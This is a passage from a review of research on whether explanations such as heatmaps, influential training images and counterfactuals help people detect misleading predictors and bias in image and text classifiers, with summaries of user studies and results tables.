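A person who finds a misleading predictor usually wants to fix the problem. In a 2025 follow-up, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave the hybrid dashboard to all 74 of their healthcare experts. Half edited the data by hand, removing predictors and setting limits, and the other half chose from automated corrections. In ten minutes, 84% of the manual group and 67% of the automated group improved the model's accuracy. Scores on a test of understanding rose significantly in the manual group, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the automated group.

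All participants used the same dashboard, so this study cannot show whether a hybrid works better than either kind alone. It gives some support, though, to letting experts make their own changes. The researchers suggest that expert editing could also help to detect bias, but they did not measure this. They also warn that experts might introduce their own biases or overfit the model to its data. Some participants became sceptical when their changes lowered accuracy. Such scepticism would be a serious problem when searching for misleading predictors, because the right change can lower accuracy.

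Users can also correct the explanations. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the system shows a person some predictions with an explanation of each, such as a highlighted region of an X-ray. The person marks any region the model should not be using, and the system retrains the model with these corrections. This could remove a model's reliance on a hospital tag without anyone editing the training set.

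The method depends on people giving good corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani et al., 2026) tested whether the timing of a system's errors affects those corrections, because earlier work had suggested that people who see a system do well at first come to rely on it too much. Its two experiments had 713 participants in total. Each participant saw a series of heavily blurred photographs of people, with a box around the part that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. In the first experiment, the boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but for some participants accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, and for others it fell from 80% to 40%.

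The corrections were generally satisfactory, and the order of the errors had only small and inconsistent effects on the quality of the corrections. This is encouraging for collecting corrections from the public. But participants knew what a correct explanation looked like, because the researchers had told them that the box should enclose the face. A blinded user looking at an X-ray heatmap has to work out that a highlighted tag is a fault. The classifier was also fictitious, so the experiments could not show whether the corrections would have improved a model.

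### Heatmaps of the training images

*EXMOS* showed two kinds of explanation side by side and left users to connect them. Some newer methods connect them automatically. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that a list of influential training images does not show which part of each image mattered. Their method highlights the parts of a training image that most affect its influence on a particular prediction.

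It works in two steps. The software first scores each training image by comparing two gradients, one for the loss on the training image and one for the loss on the test image:

S(z, z_test) = cos(∇L(z, θ̂), ∇L(z_test, θ̂))

The cosine is 1 when the two images would change the model's parameters in the same direction and −1 when they would change them in opposite directions. This measure resembles one term of TracIn but ignores the size of the gradients, so an unusual training image with a very large gradient does not dominate the list. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, which often returned atypical images that would make little sense to a user.

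In the second step, the software calculates how much S would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly:

heatmap = ∂S / ∂(pixels of the training image)

The method reduces noise by averaging the result over many copies of the image with small random changes. The heatmap depends on the prediction being explained. When a training photograph contained both a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person for a test image of a person and the dog for a test image of a dog.

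Bacha and George tested the idea with an artificial fault. They trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no squares, and the classifier often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one of these mistakes, a Grad-CAM heatmap of the test photograph mainly highlighted the sheep, so a user could not have learned about the red square from it. The most influential training photograph showed a sheep with the square, and the new method highlighted the square in it.

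This shows how the training data can reveal a fault when the evidence is missing from the test image. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, though, because Bacha and George applied Grad-CAM only to the test photograph. An ordinary heatmap of a training photograph might have highlighted the square too. Their method's advantage may be that it chooses which training photographs to examine, since users rarely look at heatmaps of training images.

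In a second experiment, Bacha and George varied the strength of the spurious correlation by putting a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. They then put the square on test images of ships. As the share of dogs with squares rose, the classifier mistook more of the ships for dogs, and the method attributed more of the training images' influence to the square. The measure therefore tracked the model's growing reliance on the square. However, the square was visible in the test images, so this experiment did not repeat the case where an ordinary heatmap has nothing to highlight.

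They also checked whether the highlighted pixels matter for learning. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, trained the model on those pixels for one more step and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.08 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. This is reasonable evidence that the heatmaps point to useful parts of the image. Keeping the whole image reduced the loss by 0.22, so the top 20% does not capture everything the model can learn from it.

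No users took part in these experiments. A person looking for an unknown fault would have to choose a revealing mistake, look through the training images and recognise that the highlighted region was irrelevant. The last step is easy when the region is a bright red square, but it could be much harder when the fault is a difference in scanner contrast, because the method highlights pixels without identifying what they have in common.

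Bacha and George extended an approach that researchers had already used for text. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2022) retrieved the training texts that most influenced a prediction and highlighted the important words in them. This usefully extends the work of Han and colleagues, who had to name word overlap in advance, because highlighted words may help a user notice an artifact that nobody has named. Of the technical combinations described here, only this one has been tried out by people. Pezeshkpour and colleagues considered the results of their user study promising, but it was small and its participants were language researchers, so it is weak evidence about what other users would find.

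### Testing whether the model uses a pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, take the division of labour between data and model further. Their software searches the training data for suspicious patterns and then tests whether a given text classifier depends on them:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
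2. The software runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that go with a particular label. The association has to appear in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls reliably, by more than a small threshold, the software concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

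In the X-ray example, the third step would be to compare the model's labels for healthy patients' X-rays with and without the tag. The fourth would be to erase the tag from an X-ray and measure how far the predicted chance of pneumonia fell.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two classifiers trained on the same natural language inference dataset, BERT and the similar but more extensively trained RoBERTa. The data search produced ten patterns, including the word overlap and negation that earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, and these totals were the same in all three training runs. In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". The odds of contradiction were about ten times as high for these pairs as for others, but neither classifier depended on the pattern. A user who saw only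 the data would probably have considered it one of the most suspicious.

The search can also find biased predictors. In a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, six of the ten patterns contained words for groups of people. Together they covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight identities that the dataset's creators track. A simpler search for the individual words most associated with toxicity found only insults. Both classifiers depended on all ten patterns, at least when the software removed patterns that occurred together.

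Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to divide the comments into balanced groups and retrained the last layer of each classifier on them. BERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 59% to 72%, slightly above the 70% that earlier researchers had achieved with groups labelled by hand. Compared with using the simple word list, another way of reducing bias made BERT more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned any of the eight identities, but less accurate on toxic ones. A list of patterns can't show whether that is an improvement, because it depends on which errors matter more.

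The rewriting test can overstate the importance of a single pattern, because an edit that removes the pattern may change other things, and when several patterns occur together the software removes them all at once. An audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 preserved the correct label. The test can also mislead when a predictor is legitimate. For film reviews, the data search found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, yet the rewriting test detected no dependence by BERT on any of the 13 it could check. BERT presumably does use such words, but an edit that removes one while keeping the opinion will often put another in its place, so the prediction hardly changes. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the result as a success because these words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.

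The method also finds only patterns that someone can write as a simple test on the text, so it would miss a spurious correlation with a writer's style or a subtle difference in topic. For image classifiers, software would need a reliable way to recognise a hospital tag or a chest drain before it could count or remove one.

In *UNMASK*, software handles most of the tasks that *EXMOS* left to healthcare workers. It proposes the patterns, checks the associations and tests the model, so a person only has to read a short list of named patterns and decide which are acceptable. That should be easier than interpreting five displays at once. However, apart from the audit of the edits, the main experiments involved no people, so it is not yet known whether users would understand the list or make good decisions with it.

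## Whether either kind reveals a bias the user does not already suspect

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody knew about the fault before looking at an explanation. Koh and Liang had removed the children from the hospital records, Han and colleagues had read about word overlap, and Bacha and George had added the red squares. Sceptics think explanations can confirm a suspicion but seldom create one. A user who has never thought about hospital tags may overlook one in a heatmap. If the user already suspects the tag, they can test it without an explanation by erasing it from a few X-rays and seeing whether the predictions change.

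Some writers on medicine take a similar view for other reasons. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 paper on clinical decision support, describes the position that a system's performance matters more than its explainability, as long as tests have shown it to be accurate enough.

The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in the horse photographs is a counterexample, because nobody had planted it. But they were experts in heatmaps and had two models to compare, and most users have neither advantage.

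### Three planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the sceptical position most directly. They trained image classifiers to judge children's stage of bone development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a signal unrelated to the right answer to the training images for one class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, it marked children who had not reached puberty.

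A model can ignore a planted signal, so the researchers measured each model's reliance with a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to some other class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the signal's class:

spurious score = P(signal's class after adding the signal | another class before)

They called a model spurious ("faulty" below) if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal ("sound" below) if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The toy X-ray model labels all 50 patients without tags as healthy. Adding a tag would switch all 50 to "pneumonia", so its spurious score is 1. The model trained with the tags cropped out would score 0.

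Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanations from faulty and sound models, using three measures:

- *Known signal*: how closely the faulty model's heatmap of an image with the signal matches an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- *Cause for concern*: how closely the faulty model's heatmap of an image without the signal matches the sound model's. A high score is bad, because a user who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
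- *False alarm*: how closely the two models' heatmaps match on an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound model would appear to share the fault.

They measured the match with the structural similarity index, on which 1 means that two images are identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

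| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

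All four methods are variations on the gradient heatmap. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of an image.

The heatmaps showed the tag reasonably well to someone who knew to look for it, but showed the blur poorly. When the researchers compared the sound model's heatmaps of tagged X-rays with the ideal heatmap for a faulty model, the scores were 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model's own heatmaps. Someone checking for the tag could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the sound model relied on it.

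The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the tag give no sign of the fault. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, clearly fits their conclusion. The differences found with the other three methods may still have been useless in practice, because a user would rarely have a sound model for comparison and any two networks produce somewhat different heatmaps.

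The other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing the signal. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they supplied that too. When they supplied only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. They also tried software that proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

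When the model was faulty, more of the training images that influence functions ranked highest contained the signal. To use this, a user would have to pick a test image with the signal and notice what the training images shared. The share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class, a common quality check, was also higher for faulty models. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give false confidence.

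### What 200 people recommended

Similarity scores can't show what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants assessed dog-breed classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or the predictions alone. Some were blinded, while the others knew about potential spurious signals. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

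| Explanation | Blinded, sound model | Blinded, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations was effective for blinded users, and that among informed users only those with TCAV rejected the faulty model. The ratings support only the narrower conclusion that blinded users did not reject the faulty model, since a 3 is the middle of the scale. Blinded users who saw an explanation still gave it a lower median rating than those who saw none, and the researchers report that all three differences from the control group were statistically significant.

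Blinded users of SmoothGrad and TCAV also rated the sound model one point above the faulty one, as expected if the explanations helped. Users of influence functions gave both models a 3, so those explanations seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

A one-point gap may arise by chance, however. Informed users who saw only predictions, without explanations, rated the faulty model one point *above* the sound one.

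Willingness to deploy a model is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found its fault. A participant might distrust a messy heatmap without noticing the tag, or notice the tag and consider it harmless. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, and counting how many named the planted signal would be more informative than the medians.

The informed users' ratings are also a problem for the sceptics. If explanations were good at confirming suspicions, being told about possible signals should have lowered users' ratings of the faulty model. It lowered the median rating from 3 to 2 for TCAV but did not change it for SmoothGrad or influence functions.

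### Do explanations contain the information?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown fault. They first criticised the measures. In a test with simple shapes, an ideal heatmap they constructed scored 1.000 for a known signal and one of pure noise scored 0.965, so the measure barely distinguished them. This may be less of a problem for X-rays, because Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between pairs of random images.

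Their alternative replaces the human user with a trained classifier:

1. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise across the image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models.
2. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell, from a single explanation, whether the model behind it was faulty.
3. They tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

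The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5. These are the ranges across the three signals:

| Images | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.72–0.83 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.57–0.72 |

The classifier could even identify faulty models from images that did not contain the signal and belonged to unrelated classes. For heatmaps of the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time in such cases.

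This is good evidence that a planted fault leaves traces in explanations, but it does not rebut the finding about people. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that human users often cannot see these traces. Their classifier was also trained on 70 models with exactly the fault it was looking for and 70 without it, so the result does not show whether it could detect an unfamiliar fault. A more relevant test would train it on squares and stripes and then check whether it could detect noise.

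An experiment with people gives a better answer. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) returned to the problem of huskies and wolves, using a classifier that relied on the background. In each of three sessions, 242 participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. Half of the predictions they studied were wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart did not help participants predict the classifier's output.

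By the third session, participants without heatmaps predicted the classifier's output correctly 63% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps and 78% for SmoothGrad. Participants who had studied heatmaps unrelated to the classifier scored 61%, so the benefit did not come from paying more attention. This experiment has the comparison group that the original study by Ribeiro and colleagues lacked, and it shows that heatmaps can help people learn a classifier's misleading rule from examples.

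Snow and grass are much easier to recognise than a slight blur, though, and a classifier that is wrong half the time is likely to make users suspicious. Colin and colleagues also point out that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model uses but not which feature of that part, which may be why heatmaps are less useful for blur. Predicting a model's output is also a different task from judging that the model has a fault.

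### Images sorted by the model's output

An explanation has to teach users more than they could learn by looking at the model's predictions. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations do, with 240 participants and a set of artificial images called Two4Two. The images show two imaginary animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has a pair of legs set inwards, and Stretchy has them set outwards.

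In borderline cases, where the legs did not show which kind of animal it was, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a model could gain accuracy by using colour. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks, but only in clear cases, where block shape added no information. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the kind of animal.

Because the researchers generated the images, they could change one attribute at a time and see what the model relied on. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the shape of the blocks 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

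Each participant saw one of three displays. The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, running from those the model was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. The second display showed counterfactual images, which are edited versions of an image that move the model's prediction towards the other class. The third showed concepts that software had discovered inside the network, with the matching regions highlighted in example images. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, the researchers had 192 responses:

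| Correct answers | Sorted images | Counterfactual images | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Legs | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

Users did clearly better with the sorted images than with the concepts, where they did worse than random guessing. Users complained that the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so they could not tell whether colour, shape or posture mattered. Counterfactual images had a small overall advantage over sorted images, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.441).

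That average combines opposite results. Counterfactual images were significantly better at revealing the colour bias, the misleading predictor that mattered most. They were significantly worse for the background, because the edits had changed it very slightly and some people took the change as a sign that it was relevant.

The sorted images are neither a data-centric nor a model-centric explanation. They are not data-centric because the model's output determines their order, and the display contains no training labels, influential examples or error rates. Another model trained on the same data could produce a different grid. The images are not a model-centric explanation either, since users see only inputs and outputs and have to work out for themselves what the model relies on.

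In the toy X-ray example, all 50 images on the "pneumonia" side of such a grid would have a tag, and none of the 50 on the "healthy" side would, so the tag would stand out even more than it does in the patients' records. But the grid can also suggest a bias that the model doesn't have. A model trained with the tags cropped out cannot use them. If the grid showed whole X-rays sorted by that model, there would still be 37 tags on the "pneumonia" side and 13 on the "healthy" side, because tags and opacities tend to occur together.

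Users also miss many faults when they look at sorted images. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 30 people looked at a grid of 150 images; 43% found a colour bias and 47% found a rotation bias. In both experiments, the researchers named the attributes and asked about each one. A blinded user gets no such prompt, so these figures may overestimate how often people would notice the biases unaided.

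### Judging counterfactual images

Counterfactual images are a model-centric explanation that also tests the model's behaviour. In the toy example, one pneumonia patient's X-ray has both a tag and an opacity, and the model predicts a 97% chance of pneumonia. Erasing only the opacity lowers this to 69% and leaves the label unchanged, while erasing only the tag lowers it to 31% and changes the label to "healthy". Any edit that changes the label must therefore remove the tag, so a user would see the tag disappear.

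Software needs a way to make such edits without knowing about tags. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and can turn any such list back into an image. The model's output is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w, plus a constant. The counterfactual image is therefore

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw),

where α controls how far the output moves.

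According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some edits that change a prediction are uninformative because they look like faint random noise. A good counterfactual image shows a visible change, ideally to a single concept, and a set of them should reveal everything relevant to the prediction.

Counterfactual images can expose faults that other evidence does not. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) reports both expected and unexpected spurious correlations in classifiers of facial attributes. Some classifiers connected attributes that were uncorrelated in the data, which a summary of the dataset would not have revealed. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers that learned to associate fluid around the lungs with the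 view from which the X-ray was taken. Changing only the view exposed this shortcut when accuracy figures did not, but the researchers had themselves chosen to change the view.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method that uses people's knowledge without requiring them to suspect a bias first. The software edits a training image until the model's prediction changes. A "teacher", who may be a person, then judges whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. The edited image joins the training set with the new label if it did, or with the original label if it didn't. The model is then retrained on the enlarged set.

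In the toy example, a radiologist would see an X-ray before and after the software had erased the tag. The opacity is still there, so the radiologist would say that the patient still has pneumonia. The model would then learn from a pneumonia case without a tag, whether or not the radiologist had noticed the tag. This is a promising answer to the sceptics, because the radiologist needs only medical knowledge.

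The models became much more accurate. In one task, a model was supposed to classify follicles in rats' ovaries by their layers of cells but had learned to use their size. Its average accuracy across the four combinations of class and misleading predictor rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. For detecting cancer in tissue images from different hospitals, the same measure rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. But the teacher in these experiments was software rather than a person, usually a model trained on data without the spurious correlation.

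Bender and colleagues tested human feedback only on artificial images of a small square against a background, with a weaker correlation and a single round of corrections. The feedback improved the model, while random feedback left it guessing at chance level. Judging whether a square has become brighter is much easier than judging an edited tissue image, so the experiment provides little evidence of how experts would do. It also measured the corrected model's accuracy, not whether anyone discovered what had been wrong.

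The method also depends heavily on the quality of the edits. On the cancer images, the researchers tried three other ways of generating counterfactuals, and none improved the model.

### The case for testing behaviour directly

People often discover bias by using a system. Sixt and colleagues cite Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, whose users found that it favoured white people over people of colour. The users needed only pictures and the resulting crops, not an explanation of the algorithm.

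Extra explanatory information can even make users less likely to notice bias. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that used only race and gender to predict who would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Each of 83 participants reviewed eight candidates. Of the 28 who saw only the candidates' profiles, the predictions and a note on where the model came from, 12 raised a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the group that also saw accuracy statistics, and in the group that saw those statistics plus charts and similar candidates from the training data. No participant worked out the model's rule.

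Correll and colleagues chose these displays because they were accurate but unhelpful. The displays left out feature importance and showed similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the pattern. The experiment therefore shows the risk of giving users irrelevant information, but it isn't a fair test of data-centric explanations in general.

A direct test would have exposed this model immediately, because changing only a failing candidate's race or gender turns the prediction into a pass. This test is also easy to think of, since anti-discrimination law provides a short list of attributes to try. No such list exists for misleading predictors and proxies. An auditor can't erase a hospital tag or calculate its spurious score without first thinking of it, so direct testing is open to the same objection that sceptics raise against explanations.

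Structured testing may help users think of more possible problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, which guides users through the abilities a language model should have and provides templates for generating test sentences. In a user study, people with no experience of the task found significant bugs in a leading model within two hours, and those with CheckList found more severe problems than those who tested unaided. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, which uses the failures found so far to suggest what to test next. In rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, 12 of 40 users found at least two bugs with it, compared with 1 of 40 with a non-adaptive version. Some of the bugs were spurious correlations.

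Both studies show that people can find faults that nobody planted, but they compared one way of testing with another, so they can't show whether testing is better than looking at explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the model's predictions the same. Adding a third group, who could test the model but saw no explanations, would address the sceptics' claim directly.

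Users can test a model on data from a new source without suspecting a bias. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues built did noticeably worse at a third hospital system, which showed that something was wrong. Such a test does not identify the cause, and Johnson and colleagues found that users who guess the cause from a group of errors are often mistaken. An explanation may be more useful after such a test than before it, because the user now has a reason to look for a fault and can test whatever the explanation suggests.

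Software now also does some of the work of guessing which biases a model has, as *UNMASK* does for text. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent suggests an attribute that a vision model may rely on, such as a classroom setting for teddy bears. It generates images with and without the attribute, checks whether the model's scores fit this hypothesis, and revises the hypothesis for up to ten rounds. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) takes a model-centric approach and uses no bias labels. It searches a model's internal values for concepts that may be spurious. On two standard benchmarks, suppressing these concepts substantially improved accuracy for the groups where it had been lowest.

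*SPELUNKA* (2026) searches models that match images with text, and needs neither labels nor a defined task. When its developers searched a collection of faces for "person", one model returned Asian men, Asian women and smiling people more often than their share of the collection would predict. They checked 15 such associations, from several models, on a second collection, and 14 went in the same direction. A user could learn of these biases without first suspecting them, but someone would still have to decide which ones matter for a particular use.

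## Whether highlighted features or similar cases help users catch single wrong predictions

In many experiments on explanations, people see one prediction at a time and judge whether it is right, which is easier than finding a bias that nobody has mentioned. Researchers can check every answer against the recorded label, and participants need no special training, so this task has produced some of the most direct comparisons between highlighted features and similar cases. Researchers also use the results as evidence about finding faults in a model. For example, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes judging a classifier's labels as a form of model debugging.

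How well an explanation helps users catch wrong predictions is only a rough measure of how well it helps them find misleading predictors. A user who caught all ten errors of the toy X-ray model would have made a good start towards finding its reliance on the hospital tag. But an explanation that only drew attention to the lungs would expose most of those errors, and so score well, even if it hid the tag. Users also get no credit for noticing that the model's right predictions depend on the tag.

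### Everyday objects and dog breeds

The 2021 study recruited 320 lay users online. Each judged 30 photographs, seeing the label a classifier had chosen and its confidence score. Some users also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. Others saw the three nearest neighbours, here the most similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen. About half of the users worked on ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 kinds of animal and object, and the rest on 120 breeds of dog. A third of the photographs had right labels and a third had wrong ones. The remaining third were *adversarial images*, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. These are the average scores, where guessing would give 50%:

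| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score alone | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, users shown neighbours did significantly better than users shown Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, users shown neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

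The heatmaps in the third row come from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier. Users did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM, so it made almost no difference whether a heatmap described the classifier. This is a strong reason not to treat scores on this task as evidence that people understand what a model relies on.

Before each question, every user also saw a definition of the chosen category and three random training images from it. The gain from neighbours on ImageNet is therefore the benefit of seeing the most similar examples in addition to random ones.

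The averages mix ordinary photographs with adversarial ones. On ordinary photographs alone, half of which had wrong labels, users with neighbours scored 76.6% on ImageNet and 56.7% on dog breeds, against 73.2% and 58.3% for confidence alone. An explanation improves people's *discernment* if it widens the gap between how often they accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones:

| Ordinary photographs | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap (points) |
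|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence alone | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 49 |
| ImageNet, neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 53 |
| Dogs, confidence alone | 75.1% | 58.3% | 17 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 17 |
| Dogs, neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 13 |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped users accept more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones. On dog breeds, users who saw neighbours accepted more of both, and the increase was larger for wrong labels. Researchers call this *over-reliance*, meaning that people accept advice they should have rejected.

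Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless report that neighbours gave the best result on ordinary dog photographs, at 82.9%. They weighted the results to match the original dataset, in which the classifier is right about 77% of the time. Accepting more labels raises accuracy when most labels are right, so the ranking depends on how many errors the researchers include. With the acceptance rates in the table, users with neighbours would overtake users with confidence scores alone once about two thirds of the labels were right. For finding a model's faults, how well users do on the wrong labels matters more.

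Neighbours helped most on ImageNet when the classifier had little confidence in its wrong label. In those cases, users rejected 89% of the wrong labels, against 79% when they saw only the confidence score. For example, the classifier labelled a bee eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours showed that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. With dogs, the neighbours often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, and most people can't tell apart breeds such as the Gordon setter and the mountain dog.

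Confident errors were much harder to catch. When the classifier was at least 80% confident in a wrong label, users shown neighbours rejected it only 45% of the time on ImageNet and 19% on dog breeds. No other group rejected more than 44% on ImageNet or 28% on dog breeds. These errors may matter most for detecting bias, because a model that relies on a misleading predictor can be confidently wrong.

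Expertise in machine learning did not obviously help. Eleven researchers in the field did the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, almost the same as lay users, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. Neighbours again gave the higher score, but these groups are far too small to settle anything.

### Matched parts and rival classes

A similar image can mislead because the overall resemblance hides a small difference that matters. Two of the same researchers tried to fix this by showing which parts of the images matched. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that work as follows:

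1. The software finds the 50 training images most similar to the input as a whole.
2. It compares small patches of the input with patches of each training image, and re-ranks the 50 by their five best matches.
3. The commonest class among the top 20 becomes the label.
4. Users see up to five training images from that class, with boxes linking the matched patches to the input.

The display combines similar cases with highlighted features. The images also affect the decision, whereas the neighbours in the 2021 study were retrieved after the classifier had assigned its label.

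About 60 users judged bird species with each kind of explanation. These are the results for the better of the two matching methods:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 89.9% | 58.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.8% | 96.3% | 66.8% |
| Neighbours with matched parts | 69.7% | 86.0% | 46.6% |

Users who saw similar cases without the matching parts shown accepted nearly every label. Showing the matching parts made users more sceptical of both right and wrong labels, but the effect on wrong labels was about three times as large, so users got better at telling the two apart.

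Each group in the table judged a different classifier's decisions, and some classifiers may make more obvious mistakes than others. A fairer comparison is between the matched-parts group and another group that saw the same training images without the boxes. The group without boxes scored 65.7%, so the boxes added about four percentage points.

The method did not help on ImageNet, where users without explanations did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for users shown plain neighbours and 77% to 79% for those shown matched parts. This conflicts with the 2021 study, which found that neighbours helped on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their groups saw different images and decisions, which could explain the conflict. In the 2021 study, every group judged the same classifier, so it is the better guide to whether neighbours help.

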